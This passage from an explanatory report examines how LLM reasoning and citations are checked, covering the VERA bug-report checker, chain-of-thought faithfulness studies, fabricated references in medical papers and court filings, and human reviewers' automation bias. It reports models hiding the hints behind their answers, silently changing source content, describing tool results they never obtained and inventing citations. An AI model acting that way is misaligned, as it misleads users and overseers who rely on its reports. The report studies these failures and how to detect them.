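Ranking the models by their verdicts would have been a poor guide to their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 was by far the worst at verdicts but had the largest share of accepted arguments. Qwen3-32B, when given selected passages instead of the whole paper, had the best verdict rate (77.0%) among the tests that supplied evidence, but its arguments matched the expert's least often.

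The differences in accepted arguments are small, though, and the comparison favours Claude because the researchers graded explanations only where the model had reached the right verdict. Claude did so less often, perhaps on the easier claims. One researcher did all the manual grading and knew which model had written each explanation.

When the three models judged the claims without seeing the study, they called 77% to 85% of them false, a higher share than any of them reached with the full study. Every claim in the set was false, so a model could score well by rejecting health claims in general or by recalling the published reviews. A correct verdict therefore doesn't show that the model used the evidence.

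Scientific simulations provide a clearer test because the researchers know the cause of each fault. In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) took 32 programs that simulate processes such as heat flow and put small defects into copies, for instance by changing a plus sign to a minus. The defective copies still ran but produced physically impossible results. Agents could read and run the code before deciding whether it was valid.

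When Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly rejected a faulty program, its explanation contained a false claim about the code in 21% of cases and identified none of the real defects in 31%. It often detected the strange results of a flipped sign but attributed them to another part of the code. The newer Gemini 3.7 Flash found at least one real defect every time and made false claims in 3% to 5% of cases. That range covers both the low and high thinking settings, while the other figures are for the high setting only.

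Other studies also suggest that better models reason better. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026), 50% to 69% of the correct answers from three small models had flawed reasoning. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) compared GPT-5.2 with its reasoning mode on and off. The model detected about 96% of false definitions in both modes, but it made fewer mistakes in its explanations with reasoning on, an improvement that measuring detection alone would have missed.

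An LLM judge graded the explanations in the simulation study, but *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) points out that if a model can't tell whether an answer is right, it may not be able to tell whether the reasoning is right either.

### Reasoning in fixed fields

Software could check more of an argument if the model wrote it in a machine-readable form. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) presents VERA, a system that does this for security bugs.

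One such bug, use-after-free, occurs when a program frees memory and then uses it. In the paper's opening example, a function removes an entry from a store, frees the entry's memory, and then logs the entry's name, which is the bug. A model correctly reported a use-after-free but placed it several lines too early. Because of an outdated comment, it treated a helper function as freeing the memory, when the helper only removes a key from an index. A programmer who trusted this explanation would change a harmless line and leave the bug in place.

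Two security experts read the explanations that four models gave for 64 pairs of functions, each pair a faulty version and its repaired version. The paper's table reports unverifiable claims, such as guesses about code outside the excerpt, in 19% to 34% of answers. Only Claude Sonnet 5 often relied on outside knowledge, such as published bug reports. It did so in 44% of answers, and 61% of those claims were wrong. According to the abstract, about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but the paper's table doesn't show this.

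For Sonnet 5, multiplying 44% by 61% gives about 27% of answers. Adding the 34% with unverifiable claims gives 61%, if no answer had both faults. The 60% may come from this sum, but it would then describe only one model and all of its answers, right or wrong. The same sum for the other three models gives at most 21% to 28%. The text also gives a figure of up to 80% for pairs in which models called both versions of a function faulty, but the highest figure in the table is 58%.

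The models' verdicts were correct only 46% to 60% of the time. Guessing would get half of them right, since each pair has one faulty and one repaired version. Many of the correct verdicts were therefore lucky, so bad reasoning behind them isn't surprising.

VERA makes the model fill in a record with four blocks:

1. The variables that matter, their starting states, and the operations on memory.
2. A trace of each operation in order, with the route through the code and the resulting change of state, such as from "allocated" to "freed".
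3. A claim about each type of bug, saying whether it is present.
4. The verdict.

Eight stages then check the record. The table's last column shows the share of planted flaws that each stage caught across five types of bug and, for the two LLM stages, across three judge models.

| What the stage checks | Method | Planted flaws caught |
|---|---|---|
| The record lists the right variables and operations | Fixed rules | 53–68% |
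| The code justifies every assumption | LLM | 20–100% |
| The trace uses only routes the record has declared | Fixed rules | 100% |
| The trace doesn't rely on code that can never run | Fixed rules | 44–91% |
| The trace skips no listed operation on a variable it follows | Fixed rules | 59–71% |
| Each change of state follows from its operation | Fixed rules | 100% |
| Two names for the same memory share one state | LLM | 17–100% |
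| The verdict agrees with the trace and the claims | Fixed rules and an LLM | 100% |

In the opening example, applying the rules shows that the record omits the actual release of the memory and the use that follows it. The rules also reject the change to "freed" at the helper function, because nothing in the code shows that the helper frees anything.

### Planting flaws in the reasoning

The fixed fields also make the checker easier to test. It takes a person to plant a particular mistake in free prose, but software can delete one step from a trace or flip a verdict, so the exact error is known. Hu and colleagues used 13 such changes to make about 2,800 faulty records. To see whether the changes were realistic, they had three LLMs list the errors in 3,000 unaltered records, and nearly all of those errors fell into VERA's eight categories.

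The rules raised almost no false alarms in this test, but the set-up made that likely. The researchers planted flaws mainly in records with no errors or only minor ones, and they didn't count problems that were already there. The test therefore can't show how often VERA wrongly rejects an ordinary record. As with SAURON, a high score on planted faults may not carry over to errors that models make on their own.

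The paper's table contradicts its claim that VERA matched or beat an LLM judge on every stage that relies mainly on rules. For skipped operations, Mistral Large as judge caught 94% to 100% of the flaws with almost no false alarms, compared with 59% to 71% for VERA's rules and 10% to 44% for GPT-4.1. The paper's text gives VERA's figure for this stage as 91.5%. Mistral was also better at checking the list of variables, but it raised false alarms in 9% to 26% of cases on three other stages, so it is not a better judge overall. All three judges are older models, and a current one might do better.

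The researchers then ran VERA on about 9,800 records from six models. Mistakes were as common in records with right verdicts as in those with wrong ones. For example, the rules on changes of state found errors in 39% of records in both groups. The verdict contradicted the rest of the record in 64% of records with a right verdict and 59% of those with a wrong one.

The results from Hu and colleagues don't support their suggestion to use VERA to filter out bad bug reports. Their comparison with other judges implies that VERA found at least one error in at least 91% of records. As a filter, it would reject nearly every report, and it would reject right and wrong verdicts equally often, so a manager couldn't use it to decide which reports to believe. VERA would be more useful for directing a reviewer to the step that needs attention.

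The paper's best-known figure, that an ordinary LLM judge misses 87% of the reasoning errors VERA exposes, has similar problems. It counts every error VERA reports as real. The ordinary judge also read a separate free-form explanation instead of the record, and that explanation may not have contained the same error. The paper's own table of agreement between the two methods implies a miss rate of at most 59% to 78%, depending on the judge.

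### What the record buys and what it costs

Even with these doubts, the record makes it easy to find some errors that good prose can hide. In one case, Sonnet 5 recorded that a pointer was null, used it in the next step, and then declared that the code had no null-pointer bug. A fixed rule catches this contradiction, but an LLM judge that reviewed the same case called the analysis correct.

An ordinary trace records what the agent did but not how it argued, so it doesn't allow this kind of check. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) makes the same point about research agents and proposes that they record which source supports each claim, and how.

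Hu and colleagues must write a new specification for each type of bug, defining the possible states, the operations that change them and the condition that counts as a violation, and then adapt the record and the rules. Models must also be able to fill in the record. Five of the six did so at least 97% of the time, but a quarter of Nemotron's records were unreadable. An agent could also look more reliable by writing less, because a sparse record contains fewer claims that a rule could reject.

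The shop could improve on its five original checks by designing a record for findings that name a cause. The record might have fields for the date of the supposed cause, the measure that changed, the total it is a share of, a comparison group, and the other explanations the agent considered. The refund finding would fail because the fields for total orders and comparison group would be empty.

Suppose the agent fills in the missing fields and names customers in another region, where prices didn't change, as the comparison group. Software can confirm that the field has an entry and that its numbers match the database, but not whether the two regions were otherwise alike. That similarity is an unstated assumption, and VERA leaves checking such assumptions to an LLM. With GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-V3 as judge, that stage caught only 20% to 55% of planted flaws. The shop would also need a different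 record for forecasts and another for comparisons between products.

### Is this the reasoning the model used?

VERA checks what the model wrote, but the model may have reached its verdict another way and then written the record to match. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer.

One common test puts a hint in the prompt, such as a remark suggesting that the answer is B. If the model switches to B because of the hint but never mentions it in its reasoning, the reasoning is unfaithful because it leaves out a cause of the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews several studies in which models frequently left out the hint. Mobini and colleagues note that these models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 in 2025, though both are now old. However, *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained to reason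 were much more faithful than ordinary ones, though that work used only one kind of hint. Reasoning also tends to be faithful when the model has to write it out to solve the task.

Another method tests whether each stated step is necessary for the answer. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), fewer than 18% of the steps stated by general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, were necessary. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share was 54% on school mathematics problems. The paper calls the unnecessary steps decorative. That may be too harsh, since a model could use a step and still reach the same answer another way when the step is missing.

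Models can also change a source's content without disclosing it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined cases where a model was required to stay faithful to a source but changed its content. In 65% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning texts on one set of sources, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then overrode it. GPT-4o most often discussed the document's structure and never mentioned the change. A reviewer could notice Claude's change by reading the reasoning, but would have to compare GPT-4o's output with the source to find the change.

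A model's description of careful checking doesn't prove that it checked carefully, either. Mobini and colleagues scored summaries of GPT-5.5's reasoning for signs of caution and for mentions of verifying authors and titles. Both were more common at high effort, where the references were also better. But within each effort setting, summaries that described more checking didn't consistently come with better references. The model had no search tool, so any check it described could only have relied on memory. Harder topics may have led to both more caution and worse references, which could hide a real benefit. Even so, this study doesn't support a confidence rule that rewards phrases such as "I verified the authors".

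A buyer can't easily look up how faithful a model is. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but use different methods, and Google DeepMind doesn't systematically include such tests in its safety reports.

If the recorded argument is sound and its evidence is real, the finding has good support even if the model guessed it, just as a Lean proof is valid whatever produced it. Faithfulness matters more when the shop uses past records to decide whether to trust the agent's next finding. An agent that guesses and then writes a good justification may guess wrong next time and justify it equally well.

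Something outside the evidence can also influence the answer. If the manager asks "Did the price change push refunds up?", the agent may blame the price change because the question suggested it, and the record will list two refund counts but not the influence of the wording. The shop can test for this without relying on the agent's account by asking about the refunds in several fresh runs, mentioning the price change in only some of them, and comparing how often the agent names it as the cause.

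## Errors found in published papers, court filings and consultancy reports

The errors described so far come from tests and audits, where nobody had approved the text before researchers examined it. A journal article or court filing has an author who vouched for it, and often an editor, referee or colleague also read it. Some errors still get past all of these people, including some that a simple check would have stopped.

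### Invented references in medical papers

In May 2026 *The Lancet* published a letter by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, who had looked for references to nonexistent papers in the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. Their search covered January 2023 to 18 February 2026 and included 2,471,758 papers with 125.6 million references, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). The team could check the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed assigns to each article it lists.

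CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method:

1. Software fetched the record behind each identifier and measured how closely its text matched the reference as printed.
2. References that didn't match went through a series of filters to remove false alarms.
3. Software then searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar.
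4. A reference missing from all four counted as fabricated. If the paper existed but had a different identifier, the reference counted as an ordinary error.

The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the total as 4,406. Checking that number against the audit would have caught the error.

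The system's precision, the share of flagged references that were in fact invented, was 91%. If that holds for all 4,046 flagged references, about 360 were real, which is an excellent false alarm rate of roughly one in 270,000 across 97.1 million references. But the team tested precision on only 500 records and didn't estimate what share of invented references the system missed, so 4,046 is a poor guide to how many invented references there are.

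The audit found about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Most of the coverage describes this as a more than twelvefold rise. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose less, about tenfold, from one in 2,828 to one in 277. The two measures differ because some papers have many fabricated references. In one urology paper, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated, and all 18 fitted the paper's narrow surgical topic and named real urologists.

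The sharp rise began in mid-2024, which fits the spread of language models plus the usual publication delay, but Topaz and colleagues say their audit can't determine the cause. They mention paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) and changes in indexing as other possible causes. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 published papers by the time of the audit.

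### A count about twenty times higher

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, reached a much higher figure with a different method. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from PubMed Central and three repositories of preprints (papers posted before peer review). Some titles failed to match even before language models were widely used, because of misprints or obscure sources, so the researchers took that earlier failure rate as a baseline and counted only the later excess as invented.

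By August 2025 the excess in PubMed Central was 0.27% of references, or about one in 370. In late 2025 the Lancet audit found about one in 7,700, assuming the average number of checkable references per paper hadn't changed. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice as many as the Lancet audit found in PubMed Central's open-access part over three years.

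Much of the gap probably arises because the Lancet audit covered only references with PubMed identifiers. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier, so the audit could include a reference to it only if the reference carried another publication's identifier. The audit left out 28.5 million references without identifiers, which probably include most of the invented ones.

An editor can't use the higher estimate to identify which references are invented, and anything else that has made titles harder to match since 2022 would inflate it. The best-known figure from the study, 146,932 invented references in 2025, is also based on the assumption that the trends up to August continued to the end of the year.

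The study does give the best available estimate of how many invented references human review removes. Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had contained unmatched references, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. This figure leaves out preprints that journals rejected, some perhaps because a referee noticed the references. On the arXiv repository, where moderators screen papers but don't systematically check references, an estimated 78.8% of invented references got through.

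### What a lookup would cost a journal

Looking up references before peer review, as Topaz and colleagues recommend, would have stopped most of these, but most flags would be false alarms. The first title search by Zhao, Wang and colleagues failed to match 4.9% of references. At that rate, a paper with 50 references would produce two or three flags. At the PubMed Central rate, only about one such paper in seven would contain an invented reference, so an editor would have to check about 18 flags to find one.

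Most of the false flags came from titles that the software misread and from sources, such as news articles, that scholarly databases don't list. The researchers used a language model to clean up the entries, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%, and then searched Google Scholar for the rest. Their check is therefore not fully deterministic.

A matching title also isn't enough to show that a reference is correct. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 100 faulty references in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Two thirds were completely made up, and all 100 had several details wrong. A lookup that stopped at the first correct detail could pass some of the other third.

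The databases are also getting less reliable. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and a growing number of these entries match no real publication. Zhao, Wang and colleagues accepted a reference if several papers cited the same title, so an invented paper can pass their check once enough authors have copied the reference.

Editors also disagree about what to do with a paper once a lookup has found an invented reference. In a commentary on the Lancet audit, two former editors of medical journals called for retraction. Topaz told Retraction Watch that a correction may be enough if one or two invented references are incidental to the findings, as he thinks many are. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, criticised the audit for not separating references that a paper's conclusions depend on from those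 that hardly matter. No database records that distinction, so someone has to read the paper and judge whether the argument still works without the reference.

Hosseini considers inaccurate citations of real papers a bigger problem than citations of invented ones, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues agree that these inaccurate citations are more common and harder to detect. Neither the Lancet audit nor the study by Zhao, Wang and colleagues counted them.

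### Three kinds of error in court filings

Court cases provide some evidence on misused sources, because opposing lawyers have good reason to read what a filing cites. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. His *AI Hallucination Cases* listed 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026. The total had passed 2,000 by November, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

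Legal Reader (2026) reports that LawDistrict, a legal website, analysed 3,609 such errors and sorted them into the same three main kinds as Charlotin's database.

| Error | Share | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The cited case doesn't exist | 53% | Looking up the citation |
| The case exists but doesn't contain the quoted words | 20% | Searching the text of the case |
| The case exists but doesn't say what the filing claims | 26% | Someone reading the case |

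On these figures, two simple checks would have caught nearly three quarters of the recorded errors. The Free Law Project, a non-profit, offers a free tool for the first check. The tool compares citations with more than 18 million in the project's database and flags any it can't find. Hicks, writing for the project, says it doesn't check whether a case supports the point, which "still takes a careful read".

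A filing's citations have to be checked against a record that the filer can't supply. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem of AI-fabricated citations famous, the lawyers answered doubts about their citations by submitting copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

In a 2025 case in the Delaware Court of Chancery, a motion attributed the sentence "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery" to an earlier decision. The judge found that the decision didn't contain the sentence, and she couldn't find it in any other case. Text matching against the cited decision would have flagged the quotation before the motion was filed.

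Hicks adds two kinds of mistake that the table leaves out. A filing may rely on a real case that a later court has overturned. Software can catch this with a citator, a database that tracks how later courts have treated each decision. A filing may also concede a point the client didn't need to, which only a lawyer who knows the case will notice. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes made such concessions.

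Human review failed in every recorded case, at least on the side that filed the document. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that five lawyers for one company had broken the rules by signing filings with invented and misdescribed authorities. Sometimes the errors reach the decision itself. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that don't exist.

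### A corrected brief that was still wrong

*Leiske v. Kidd*, in the same Delaware court, shows that fixing a citation is different from fixing a claim. In January 2026 the defendants pointed out invented citations, quotations and statements of law in the plaintiffs' brief. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day that he had used an AI tool to revise the brief and had not checked the citations before filing it. He then filed a corrected version.

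In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (Will, 2026), the judge describes a correction in which the lawyer removed the quotation marks around false statements of law but kept the statements. For instance, the corrected brief still cited a 2002 decision for the idea that people who manage a company usually share its financial interests. The decision exists, but it concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and doesn't contain that idea.

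The lawyer insisted that his authorities were real and supported his arguments. A lookup would have broadly confirmed that the authorities in the corrected brief were real. A text match would have flagged nothing either, because it compares only words inside quotation marks. The two checks would therefore have given the corrected brief a better result than the original, although its account of the law was just as wrong.

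*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports from a later ruling that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had given the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. In her July order, Will wrote that a lawyer can't delegate the duty to make reasonable inquiries, whether to a paralegal or to an AI program. She demanded affidavits from the lawyer and the firm.

### Errors that nobody recorded

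LawDistrict's percentages cover only errors that somebody noticed, and some errors are much easier to notice than others. An opponent can show in a minute that a case was invented by searching for it and finding nothing. Proving that a filing misdescribes a real case is harder, because the opponent has to read the case and the other side can argue for a different reading.

If some kinds of error are noticed more often than others, the mix of reported errors can differ greatly from the mix of all errors. Nobody has measured the real detection rates, so as a made-up example, suppose that courts and opponents notice 90% of invented cases, 60% of false quotations and 30% of misdescribed cases. LawDistrict's shares were 53% invented cases, 20% false quotations and 26% misdescribed cases. After correcting for these detection rates, the shares among all errors would be 33%, 19% and 48%. The two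 simple checks would then catch about half of all errors instead of three quarters.

An error must also look like the work of AI to enter the database. An invented case is much clearer evidence of AI use than a misdescribed real one, which a judge may put down to ordinary advocacy because lawyers stretched the meaning of cases long before language models existed.

The entries fit this explanation. Among the 50 newest decisions that Charlotin listed in early May 2026, 15 involved misdescribed material, and in 13 of those the filing also cited something that didn't exist. Perhaps the invented source made the judge suspicious enough to read the rest. This is weak evidence, because careless authors may simply make both kinds of error. But if misdescription were about as easy to detect by itself, more than two of the 50 decisions would probably involve it without an invented source.

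Charlotin offers his own reference checker, so he has some interest in the problem looking large. This matters little here because the entries are court decisions that anyone can look up.

If lookups work, the mix of errors should shift towards the kinds they miss as more lawyers look up their citations. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often appears as false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). This fits the expected shift, although it is the court's impression rather than a measurement.

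### A consultancy report

Consultancy reports are harder to study because clients keep most of them private. In 2025, however, the Australian government published Deloitte's review of the computer system it uses to penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The government had agreed to pay A$440,000 for the review. Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, then found that the review cited works that don't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

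Deloitte confirmed that some references were wrong and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. A revised version removed the quotation and disclosed that the team had used a language model. The department said that the recommendations hadn't changed.

A lookup and a text match would have caught both kinds of fault Rudge reported. But he also noticed that the revised report often replaced one invented reference with several real ones while keeping the claim. He took this to mean that the original claim hadn't been based on any particular evidence. That may be too harsh, since a consultant can know something from experience and look for a source afterwards. Still, a lookup would pass the new references whether the team had read them or just searched for something that fitted.

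An expert outsider found these faults only because the government had put the report online. Outsiders can't check a private report, and the client may not know the field well enough to notice an odd citation. The known cases therefore don't show how often consultancies make such errors. Neither do counts from companies that sell detection software, such as GPTZero, because these companies choose what to examine and benefit from alarming results. Their examples are more useful than their totals, because anyone can confirm that a reference is invented by searching for it.

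### Copying fields instead of checking them

Developers can prevent invented references by having software, not the model, copy the authors, title and year from a database record. The model still selects which record to cite and writes the claim about it.

The Microsoft registry of fields mentioned at the start applies this idea to another kind of document. The tool turns the log of a work shift into a summary for the next crew and for people who monitor compliance. In the first prototype, a language model read the whole log and wrote the whole summary in a fixed format. Every summary passed the format check, but none had content in every required section. The next crew could have read a summary that listed no pending tasks because the model had left them out.

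The engineers then listed every field of the summary in a spreadsheet and asked whether its value already existed in the log. For over half of the fields, including times, entry numbers and the severity that the operator had assigned, it did. The new version has four steps:

1. Software copies those fields from the log.
2. The model answers specific questions, such as which section an entry belongs in, and ties each answer to an entry number.
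3. Software merges the two. If the model has supplied a different value for a copied field, the software keeps the log's value and records the conflict.
4. The model links each conclusion in the finished summary to log entries and states its confidence.

On 15 invented shift logs, the share of summaries with all required sections filled rose from 0% to 47%, then 73%, then 100%. The engineers made the last two gains by working out why particular logs failed. In every failing case, the operator had recorded no system conditions. When the software finds nothing, it now reports that and lists what it examined, so the crew can tell a quiet shift from a missing section.

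A report like this is good evidence that the design can be built. It also gives a strong guarantee about the copied fields, because that guarantee depends on how the software works, not on the sample. If the shop built its refund report this way, the agent couldn't write 950 instead of 590.

The 100% score is much weaker evidence. The engineers fixed the system using the same kind of invented logs they scored it on. Even 15 fresh logs would be too few to rule out frequent failures. The score also measures whether a section has content, so a summary that puts a serious fault in the wrong section could still count as a success. Microsoft acknowledges that it used no real shift logs and that no subject expert confirmed the choice of fields. It doesn't compare the summaries with ones written by people, or report how many of the model's judgments were wrong.

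The fourth step comes closest to replacing a human reader because it checks whether the log entries support the conclusions. Microsoft calls it the newest and least validated part of the system and leaves a rigorous human review of it for later.

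## Studies of human reviewers

Human reviewers also make mistakes, so a check's missed error rate means little without a human rate to compare it with. Few researchers have measured the human rate for LLM output. Existing studies suggest that it depends heavily on what material the reviewers can see.

### Agreement without accuracy

The three people who labelled agent runs for Gurram's study of planted errors seemed to be excellent reviewers, judging by how often they agreed. They judged the same 100 runs, each with a wrong argument planted by software, and gave the same verdict on 91. Their agreement score was 0.877, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

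The annotators' accuracy was much worse. Gurram's validator could work out the correct answer for 85 of the runs. According to *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, a majority of the annotators accepted 32 of these, and the validator rejected 13 of the 32. If the validator was right, 41% of the runs that passed human review were wrong, and the annotators missed 21% of all the wrong runs. The annotators also rejected five runs that the validator accepted, which brought the disputes to 18. The tool results did not support the annotators' verdict in any of them, though two were ambiguous. In one of those two, the agent had called an event "All Hands Meeting" instead of "All Hands".

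In eight of the 18 cases, the agent had run no tool but described a plausible result. In four, it had correctly refused a request, for example to book a slot that was already taken, and the annotators marked it wrong because their notes were written as if the booking had gone through. Those notes were the same task descriptions that misled Gurram's LLM judges. Three careful people given the same uninformative note will tend to make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence of their accuracy.

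Reviewers who have the evidence may agree less. In *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis*, Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked two pharmacists to score an LLM's reading of 20 invented insurance claims on ten measures, from 1 to 5. The pharmacists could open every document in a claim's file. Their agreement was 0.53 on a similar scale, and they differed by two or more points on 38 of 200 ratings, which a third reviewer settled. About 60% of these differences involved borderline categories, such as "moderate" or "major" severity, for which the pharmacists had no precise definition. Lieberthal and colleagues treat high agreement between reviewers as a sign of a better model, which is a mistake, because two reviewers can agree perfectly that a model's work is bad.

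Raw agreement can also flatter reviewers. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people judged 60 test cases from an LLM application without knowing that an automatic gate had passed 40 and failed 20. They agreed with each other on 83.3% of the cases. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, removes the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each evaluator had assigned the same number of passes at random. The published figures imply that one evaluator passed 48 cases and the other 54. With that many passes, they would agree 74% of the time by chance, so their kappa was only 0.359.

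The figures also imply that the more lenient evaluator rejected two of the 20 cases the gate had failed and four of the 40 it had passed, which is 10% of each group. Either this evaluator accepted many faulty outputs or the gate rejected many good ones, but agreement figures can't show which.

### Explanations that don't help

A reviewer usually has the model's explanation as well as its answer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured whether these explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

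As with the Android bug filters, ordinary accuracy can hide missed errors, because a reviewer who approves everything unread is right as often as the agent is. Zhu and colleagues therefore first record how a reviewer judges each answer without its explanation, and sort the answers into four groups:

1. Wrong answers that the reviewer accepted.
2. Wrong answers that the reviewer rejected.
3. Right answers that the reviewer rejected.
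4. Right answers that the reviewer accepted.

The score is the average, across the four groups, of the share of correct judgments when the explanation is visible. A reviewer who approves everything gets 0, 0, 1 and 1, for a score of 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

Nineteen students who had passed a screening test in mathematics and English judged an LLM's answers to competition problems. Half of the 40 answers were wrong. Each student judged eight answers without the explanation and eight others with it, and had up to four minutes for each, with no calculator or scratch paper. More accurate students earned more.

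The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without the explanation and 80.9% with it. Each condition had about 150 judgments, so the gap is about four judgments, which is too small to show that explanations do harm. The results showed no sign of a benefit either. The software also logged possible rule violations, such as leaving the browser window, for seven of the 19 students.

Three small language models judged the same answers. Without time to reason, they were right 55% of the time when they saw only the answer and 85% when they also saw the explanation. With time to reason, they were right 85% of the time when they saw only the answer. An explanation seems to help most when reviewers can't solve the problem on their own, but those reviewers would also have trouble noticing when the explanation is wrong.

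Zhu and colleagues used these models as raters in their larger tests, although the models' verdicts agreed only moderately with the students' (a kappa of about 0.5). On general-knowledge questions, they looked at a small Llama model's wrong answers that the raters had accepted at first. When the raters could see the explanation, they rejected only 29% of these answers. Rewriting explanations to be simpler or better organized didn't reliably help, but the share rejected rose to 51% when a separate fact-checking model marked the doubtful claims in the explanation.

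That result favors checks that give a reviewer new information. A manager who reads "cause not examined, no order count cited" beside the refund finding learns something that a smoother explanation wouldn't reveal. However, the fact-checker, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was much stronger than the model it was checking, and nobody tested the marked explanations on people.

More accurate models also tended to score lower on this measure, mainly because raters found their wrong answers harder to reject. Zhu and colleagues conclude that models become more persuasive as they become more capable. This may be partly true, but the questions a strong model gets wrong are often harder for anyone to judge, and sorting the answers into groups only partly corrects for that. Also, one of the study's four "frontier" models was an eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, about the size of the small models in the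 comparison.

### Automation bias

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error caused by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. People make errors of commission when they follow bad advice, as the manager would by reversing the price change. They make errors of omission when they overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as a reviewer would if they saw five passes and didn't ask about orders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the bias seems to be stronger or weaker depending on the task, the interface and the person's accountability.

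Readers may take citations as a reason to trust an answer rather than as a means of checking it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in the answers. Some participants got answers with one or five citations, and for some of these participants, the software picked the citations at random from other people's questions. People trusted cited answers more than uncited ones, even when the citations were random, although relevant citations raised trust more.

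Participants checked a citation for only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had one. Just hovering over a citation number to see the web address counted as a check. The researchers had found even the relevant citations through a web search after the model answered, so they weren't the model's sources. People who checked citations reported less trust, but doubt may have led them to check. The participants were paid volunteers with nothing at stake, and a professional reviewer would presumably check more.

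A confidence label can affect how accurate people think an answer is about as much as whether the answer is right. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer each and asked them to rate its accuracy from 1 to 5. Some of the wrong answers were dangerous, including a starting dose of 500 mg for a blood-pressure drug that patients should start at 100 mg. On average, people rated right answers 3.78 and wrong answers 3.63. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, the average rating was 3.77 for answers marked "high" confidence and 3.62 for those marked "low", although the researchers had assigned the indicators regardless of whether the answer was right. Participants gave first impressions of a screenshot, so the experiment doesn't show how well people find errors when that is their task.

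*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that links may reduce over-reliance if people follow them, or increase it if people take them as a sign of credibility. According to Warren and colleagues, its experiment found some evidence of both effects. Sources made people more confident in their own answers. Verifying the sources helped people judge when to rely on the system, but some over-reliance remained.

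People say they are more careful than this. In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, also by Warren and colleagues, 961 said they verified answers at least sometimes, though only 14 said they always did. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they verified everything and 51% said they verified selectively. One participant checked only answers that "seem wrong or unclear to me", and so would not check the refund finding, which seems neither.

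Professionals doing their own work may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, while five of the studies that found it used online workers with no stake in the outcome. Three others had experts doing realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. The count is rough, since the review's breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten, but it is a good reason not to apply Ding and colleagues' 9.8% figure to accountants.

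Even a careful reviewer can make an AI's results worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, most of them from before today's language models. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, mainly in tasks that involved making a decision. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better. If this pattern holds for reports, the shop should ask its analyst about causes and omissions, and shouldn't let anyone overrule the subtraction by eye.

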